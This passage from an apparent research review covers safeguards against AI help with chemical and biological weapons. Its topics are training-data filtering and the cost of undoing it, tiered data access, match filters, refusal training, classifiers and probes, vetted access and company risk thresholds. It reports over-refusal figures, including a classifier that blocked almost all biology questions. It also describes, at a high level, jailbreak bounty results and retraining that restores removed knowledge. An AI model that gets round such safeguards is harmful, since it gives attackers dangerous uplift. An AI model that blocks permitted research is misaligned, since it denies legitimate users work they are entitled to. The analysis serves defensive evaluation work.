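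With the small model alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, and the researchers compare only the parts of the scores above that level:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a 33% reduction. On a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would answer 337 correctly and the filtered model 308, while guessing would produce about 250 correct answers. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "33%" might imagine a much larger drop than 2.9 percentage points.

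Both scores have a margin of ±0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the reduction is between about 28% and 39%. This reduction applies to one of several thresholds the researchers tried, and it may be overstated if they chose that threshold after seeing the scores.

The unfiltered model already scored low on harmful knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know a great deal about weapons. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities at the chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. They report only a combined score for harmful knowledge, so the effect on chemistry is unknown. They recommend studying how much of the reduction further training can undo.

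### Filtering individual tokens

A filter that deletes whole documents can discard a lot of useful text. Suppose a long article about a football club contains one sentence on how a doctor treated the goalkeeper's broken wrist. To remove all medical text, a document filter must delete the whole article, while a token filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest.

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small don't show much dangerous ability, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging related knowledge of biology.

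The researchers tested two kinds of token filter. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. To decide which tokens were medical, the researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, and found about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases. They then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it on the corpus.

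For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. The researchers express its effect on medicine as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. If the model with token removal took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would match it on medical text after about one hour. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

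This does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. Rathi and Radford measured restoration separately, by counting the tokens of further training each model needed to match the unfiltered one. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as unlearning, and document filtering required 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found document filtering more than ten times as durable as circuit breaking. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and criteria for recovery, so the size of filtering's advantage is uncertain.

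The slowdown also measures how well a model predicts medical text, not its practical ability, but other tests gave consistent results. Models with either kind of filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token-filtered models also gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, and often produced confident nonsense or repeated themselves.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, although one might expect a model to be bad at refusing questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Its refusals of other questions did not notably increase. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

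When the classifier that labels tokens is fairly accurate, even a small increase in its errors makes token filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens, but this also harms the model's useful knowledge. Much larger models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

A classifier that selects tokens by subject may remove a token about medicine that teaches the model little and keep an apparently unrelated one that teaches it a lot. *Bergson* (2026) describes a program that estimates each token's effect on a model's performance. In one test, researchers further trained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biology text, leaving out some of the tokens. Leaving out those with the largest estimated effect raised the model's error on biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. This is promising,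 but the estimates require much more computation than a small classifier, and the test covered only a short period of further training.

### The cost of undoing a filter

The strongest evidence against relying on filters alone comes from protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in much the same way as language models learn from text. In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that they had trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without data on viruses.

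The filter had a larger effect on larger models. One test correlated the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory results. For virus proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by 0.071 with the filter. For other proteins, the increase was almost the same with the filter (0.231) and without it (0.232).

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to restore the 3-billion-parameter model's lost performance cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, their results imply a cost of about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times as large as their largest would cost $4,700 to $7,900. A model that size is far beyond the tested range, but the estimate suggests that size alone would not make restoration unaffordable for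 a determined group.

Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to recover what filtering had removed. In the protein models, this share grew with model size. It is therefore unclear whether filtering will become harder or easier to undo in future language models.

Maiwald and colleagues interpret the 10,000 steps as the most that recovery takes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the figure as evidence of resistance. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. This assumes that the 17 hours on two processors reported by O'Brien and colleagues was the total for all four of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*. If each run took 17 hours, the cost at the same hourly price would be about $170. Neither sum would deter someone who already had the necessary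 data and skills.

These estimates leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. Most protein data is public, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that written material about weapons may be much harder to obtain. The protein study is also limited because it trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured performance on scientific tasks, not the ability to cause harm.

Developers may be able to make filtering more expensive to undo by adding training that makes the model worse at predicting the kind of text they removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor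 applied to a filter that costs $50 to undo, undoing it would cost about $1,000, which is still affordable.

### Controlling access to new data

Filtering affects only the models of developers who do it, and others can still train on the removed data if it remains on the public web. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting some data at its source. Its Biosecurity Data Levels sort biological data into five tiers by how much each type could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model.

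| Level | Type of data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not included below | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on certain properties of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on certain properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
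| 4 | Data on enhanced versions of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

The vast majority of data would be at level 0 and stay open. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the restricted data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. She also says some developers already exclude virus data voluntarily, but have to guess which data poses a real risk.

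At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in secure research environments. They would run their programs where the data is stored instead of downloading it, and they could export only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not to train large AI models.

Data could leave such an environment in the parameters of a model trained there. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the environments to prevent users from extracting training data from trained models, and to ban exporting the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous material. The ban is safer because extraction tests can miss memorised text.

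The proposal also includes an independent board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants, but they would cover only newly created data and could not withdraw what is already public. The tiers do not cover chemistry or ordinary written instructions, so they would complement text filtering, not replace it.

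The proposal assumes that a model can't acquire an ability without training on the corresponding type of data. The protein study offers some support, since removing certain families of viruses from the training data had little effect on performance with other families. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict properties of viruses from sequences, without the laboratory measurements that the higher tiers restrict. If models can generalise this well, the tiers would need revising.

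Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift them for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, argues that this exemption would be hardest to apply early in an outbreak, when it would matter most. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and companies were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

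The objection applies mainly to the higher tiers. Under the proposal, the genome alone would probably have been at level 1, where registered users could still get it quickly. Laboratory studies of how the virus infects cells would have faced stricter controls. An automatic exemption would avoid the wait for a panel, perhaps starting when a health agency confirms that a new disease spreads between people. But it would also release sensitive data during outbreaks that turned out to be minor, and the data could not be made secret again.

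## Controlling outputs and deciding when safeguards are adequate

A model trained on filtered data can still give a dangerous answer, so developers also control what the model writes. They can block text that matches a known document, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a classifier that checks each conversation. All of these controls make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

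### How the three controls treat a bread recipe

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from passing on a bakery's private bread method, which includes this sentence: "Rest the dough under a damp cloth for forty minutes before you shape it."

A match filter compares the model's output with a list of protected documents. A filter that blocks any answer sharing six consecutive words with one of them would stop the model from copying the bakery's sentence. But the model might write "Cover the dough with a wet towel, leave it for two-thirds of an hour and then form the loaves." A baker would do the same thing after reading either sentence, but the filter would allow the second because the longest run of words they share is "the dough".

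If a developer put its whole training corpus in the filter's list, the filter would block a lot of ordinary language, including many of the everyday sentences that Barmina and colleagues collected. Listing only the hazardous documents avoids this problem, but that is the kind of index that would be most dangerous if it leaked. The developer could instead store a hash (a number computed from the words) of each six-word window. A thief could not read the text from the hashes but could still use them to check guesses.

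In trained refusal, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests to decline, and the model itself learns to recognise similar requests that are worded differently. This method does not need a list of documents, but the model still sometimes refuses a harmless question or answers a harmful one.

An output classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to recognise text on a particular subject, whether or not the language model copied that text. A bread-making classifier would probably flag both versions of the sentence, because both explain how to make bread. It would also flag a method that the language model had invented and that matched no existing document.

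| What the model is about to write | Match filter | Trained refusal | Bread-making classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's sentence, word for word | Blocks it | Usually declines | Usually flags it |
| The same instruction in new words | Lets it through | Usually declines | Usually flags it |
| An invented method that would work | Lets it through | Usually declines | Usually flags it |
| The bakery's opening hours, copied from a protected document | Blocks them | Answers | Lets them through |

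The match filter is the only one of the three that responds to copying, so it blocks something harmless in the last row. It makes sense for copyright, where the owner wants to protect the wording itself. For dangerous instructions, it could only supplement other safeguards.

### Error rates and computing costs

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training examples follow written rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 random conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

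That system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Context matters because a line such as "now add another spoonful of it" is hard to classify without the text that shows what "it" refers to. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce it.

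Using two stages was one way of reducing compute. A small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since a false alarm only leads to a second check. It uses about a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, 100 conversations take about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total.

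The researchers then replaced the first stage with something much cheaper, a linear probe. While a model processes a token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation a by a learned weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In training, the researchers average the score s over several consecutive tokens so that one alarming word doesn't determine the result. Suppose "poison" in a summary of a detective novel scores 4, and the seven tokens around it score −2 each. The word alone would give a 98% probability of harm, but the average score of −1.25 gives 22%. The final system uses a probe for the first stage and combines a probe with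 a separate classifier for the second.

| System | Refusals or flags | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair of classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals on real traffic | 23.7% on top of the model |
| Exchange classifier | Tuned to 0.1% on a public set of chats | About 50% more than the 2025 pair |
| Two stages without probes | Second stage tuned to 0.1% on the same chats | 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier |
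| Two stages with probes | 0.05% on real traffic | Over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier |

Based on these figures, the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This is only an estimate, because the systems guarded different models. Either way, the extra compute is no longer a good reason for a company to go without classifiers.

On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flagged conversations, compared with 38,000 at 0.38%. Even a low overall rate can place a considerable burden on biologists, because the average includes people who ask for poems or spreadsheet help and almost never trigger a weapons classifier. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and all the flags fell on them, 5% of biology conversations would be flagged at the lower rate.

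Measuring how many harmful answers get through is much harder, because nobody knows how many harmful requests real users make. Cunningham and colleagues instead had testers look for a single strategy that would defeat the classifiers and make the model answer eight questions related to such weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an unguarded model's answer did. A strategy that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

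| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier appears to be about twice as secure as the earlier pair, but the evidence is weak. If both systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The final system had the lowest rate, and in over 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a strategy that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found such strategies for the two-stage system without probes, using substantial effort and automated tools. These results suggest that a few people have the skill and persistence needed to defeat these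 classifiers.

None of these tests checks whether an answer came from the training data, so a good result doesn't show whether the model has memorised a hazardous document.

### What Fable 5's blocked questions show

A cautious classifier setting affects ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic preferred this to delaying the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

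Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People who ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology should now see far fewer interruptions.

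The 85% is a reduction in interventions, so if 100 questions triggered the old classifier, about 15 trigger the new one. It doesn't measure the share of all biology questions the classifier still blocks. A classifier can also trigger less often because it misses more harmful content, so the figure would be more informative alongside a miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but gives no number.

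### Vetted access for scientists

Even a very accurate classifier can't distinguish good intentions from bad ones when both lead to the same question. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about those components could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner, so it helps to know who is asking.

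Vetted access gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for approved users. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models will continue to block professional biology and drug development. The company is working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists, also described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and has enrolled the first participants. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals more permissive safeguards on several Claude models.

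OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its specialised biology model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's ordinary models and asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

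These programmes mostly suit people who work for an established institution. A scientist at a small company or in a country with few recognised laboratories may ask equally good questions but have more trouble proving it. Vetting can also fail, because an approved user can turn malicious or lose a password. It would be reasonable to keep logs on approved users, monitor them to some extent, and give them only the abilities their work requires.

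### Why output controls do not bind open-weight models

These safeguards depend on a company running the model. A match filter, a classifier and a probe that reads the model's activations are all separate from the model itself, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Refusal comes with the download, but further training can remove it. Vetting has no effect once anyone can obtain a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies if it discovers a problem.

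A developer can still control what the model learns before release. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. This is the right place to intervene, since the user cannot simply switch the filter off. But a developer that says it filtered its data also needs to give figures showing how much harmful knowledge the filtering removed, because Anthropic's experimental filter left most of the model's measured harmful knowledge in place.

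### Anthropic's thresholds

Developers of the most capable models set capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of novel ones.

Anthropic (2026) writes in its Transparency Hub that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively treated that way. This is a precaution and does not mean that tests proved Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold. In the same document, Anthropic writes of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1.

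Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. Expert testers found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific mistakes that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. The company therefore judged that the model couldn't replace scarce human experts.

Opus 5.5 nevertheless has two sets of safeguards. The first uses real-time classifiers and other measures to prevent help with known weapons. The second restricts dual-use research biology, as on the Fable models. Anthropic gives the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 only the first, narrower set, although it treats them as CB-1 models too. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, without human experts, because the model is well behind the most capable ones.

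ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company policies, describes a 2026 change in the higher threshold's wording that Anthropic calls a clarification. The earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer one requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

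Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June, says that the related model Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. A reader could argue that such a model had crossed the threshold as Anthropic first worded it. In July, Anthropic placed Opus 5 between the same two thresholds.

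### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical. It treats its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as High for biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. OpenAI's system card reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with cut-offs based on the performance of human experts. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI gives a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

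| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Laboratory knowledge that is seldom written down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

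Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, but it passed the one for unwritten knowledge only because about 16 refusals count as correct. Counting refusals this way is sensible for an upper bound, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people may change its conclusion.

A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI tests for this by asking the model to predict the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra missed all four cut-offs. It came closest on a protein design test, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the real results, against a cut-off of 0.600.

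OpenAI says it was difficult to set cut-offs for the three newest of these tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It is also retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to find the single correct candidate among five without knowing how many were correct, and some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the computer environment. OpenAI uses the biology tests to decide the level for both biology and chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

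Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers severe risks from high-impact capabilities and centres on critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says in an April 2026 update that it has added tracked capability levels in some domains. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a model with a critical capability needs a safety case before general release. A corporate governance body must approve this written argument that severe risks are acceptably low.

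Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached the critical level in biology. She told Axios that Google would not launch a model at that level without appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Google also gives trusted researchers and governments access to some models, and its framework classes such restricted releases as low-risk.

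Google looks for scenarios in which a model gives an attacker meaningful uplift that leads to severe additional harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of this harm highly uncertain, because there is little historical or experimental evidence. The same uncertainty applies to the other companies, whose thresholds each rest on a judgement about how test scores translate into casualties.

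### What official standards require

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to comply with them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the code is voluntary, though it may also influence what people expect of developers outside Europe.

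Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they do this using defined risk tiers and built-in safety margins. Measures to keep the risk acceptable include filtering, refusal training, monitoring and phased access. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a mitigation that may be appropriate. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market.

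The code therefore covers training data, outputs and evidence, but it largely leaves developers to decide what is enough, using their own risk tiers. None of the measures in these summaries sets a limit on how much hazardous text a model may reproduce.

American rules don't set a permitted rate for reproducing training data, and neither does the draft guidance on misuse risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Under that guidance, which is voluntary, developers would assess how people might misuse a model and manage that risk before release.

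California passed a frontier AI law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would usually cover a passage copied word for word from an open web page, which is the easiest kind of output to trace.

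### The dispute over what is adequate

Part of the case for layering safeguards is that a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses. If refusal stops 90% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 95% of the rest, only 0.5% get through. Anyone whose request gets through must still succeed in the laboratory, which few novices in the uplift trial managed. If the remaining uplift is small, a company could reasonably release the model. Anthropic takes roughly this view of Mythos 5.1, whose remaining catastrophic risk it calls low but not negligible.

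Critics can reply that requests that fool the model may also tend to fool the classifier. In that case, the classifier might catch only half of the 10% of requests that get past the model, and 5% would get through. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, they have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

But a company that hosts its model can see those attempts. In this example, the model would refuse about 450 of the 500 requests and the classifier would catch about 47 more, which is more than enough to justify closing an account. Layered safeguards are more convincing when someone watches for repeated blocked requests than when each request is judged alone. Still, even a very small chance of a very large disaster may be unacceptable, and testing a classifier cannot determine what probability is acceptable.

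Others want to filter dangerous text out of the training data. Their best argument is that filtering still protects a model after it is stolen and doesn't depend on spotting bad requests. The filtering experiments support this only in part, because a user can put the missing text in the prompt or restore the knowledge with further training. Filtering looks worthwhile as one safeguard, especially for a small set of clearly hazardous documents, but the other safeguards are still needed.

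Other critics object to the developer making the decision. The developer chooses the thresholds, designs most of the tests and interprets the results, and it loses money if it finds the safeguards inadequate. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, says the new framework is an improvement but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

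Companies can answer that outsiders already take part. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biological capabilities before release, including those of a version without the usual refusals. Companies can also point out that they apply safeguards before they have proof of danger, as with CB-1 and High. That is a good answer for the lower thresholds, where caution leads to more protection. An independent opinion would be most valuable at the higher thresholds, where the company concludes that a model has not crossed them.

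Many scientists worry about the opposite mistake, which is blocking useful research. A researcher who wants to make a live vaccine has to grow the organism that causes the disease, so a classifier that blocks dangerous biology also blocks much useful biology. Delays to medicines also harm patients, even if nobody can name them. Developers reply that better classifiers and vetted access will recover most of the lost value. The 85% reduction is some evidence for this, at least for patients and students. The claim is still mostly unproven for professional researchers, since Fable still blocks their questions and the programme for Mythos-class models has only just begun.

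The last objection is that safeguards often restrict what is already public, so a refusal inconveniences honest users and stops nobody, because anyone refused can open a textbook. This is hard to dispute when the output is an exact copy of an easily found page. It is less convincing when the answer selects from 20 papers, fixes the reader's mistake and explains what to do next. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". Outsiders can't fully check this claim because it is based on the company's own assessments, but showing that the individual facts are in a library wouldn't refute it.

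Developers would reduce much of the disagreement if they published a comparison of each kind of output with what is already on the web. They could then unblock the answers that are freely available and focus their safeguards on the rest.

### Evidence for hosted and open-weight models

Developers may need very different evidence for the same model depending on how they release it. Without safeguards, a model might give useful answers to 60 of 100 test questions about a protected subject, but to only two when it is behind refusals and classifiers. A company that hosts the model can reasonably cite the lower figure if it also shows that the safeguards hold up against skilled attackers. For an open-weight release, the relevant figure is at least 60, and further training may raise it.

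| Question | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What should testers examine? | The whole system, with its classifiers and monitoring | The model alone, with refusals removed |
| What may the attacker do? | Try many prompts and open several accounts | Also retrain the model and connect it to other tools |
| What does data filtering have to show? | That it reduces what gets past the other layers | That the knowledge stays out after realistic further training |
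| What if a test missed something? | The company can change or withdraw the service | Existing copies remain in use |
| What else could undo the safeguards? | Theft of the model or misuse by an approved user | Cheaper training methods and newly published data |

For the hosted model, the evidence should include miss rates, false-alarm rates for both biologists and all users, and how quickly the company notices repeated attempts. It should also cover security, because a stolen model is in effect an open-weight one. The company can start with a broad classifier and relax it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

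A developer that plans to release a model's parameters should give a capable team the model, a realistic budget and suitable data, and measure how much dangerous ability the team can restore. It should compare the result with existing open-weight models and with what people could do without any model. If the new model clearly exceeds both, the developer needs a wide safety margin, because the team can test only current methods and people will still have copies of the model when better methods are developed.
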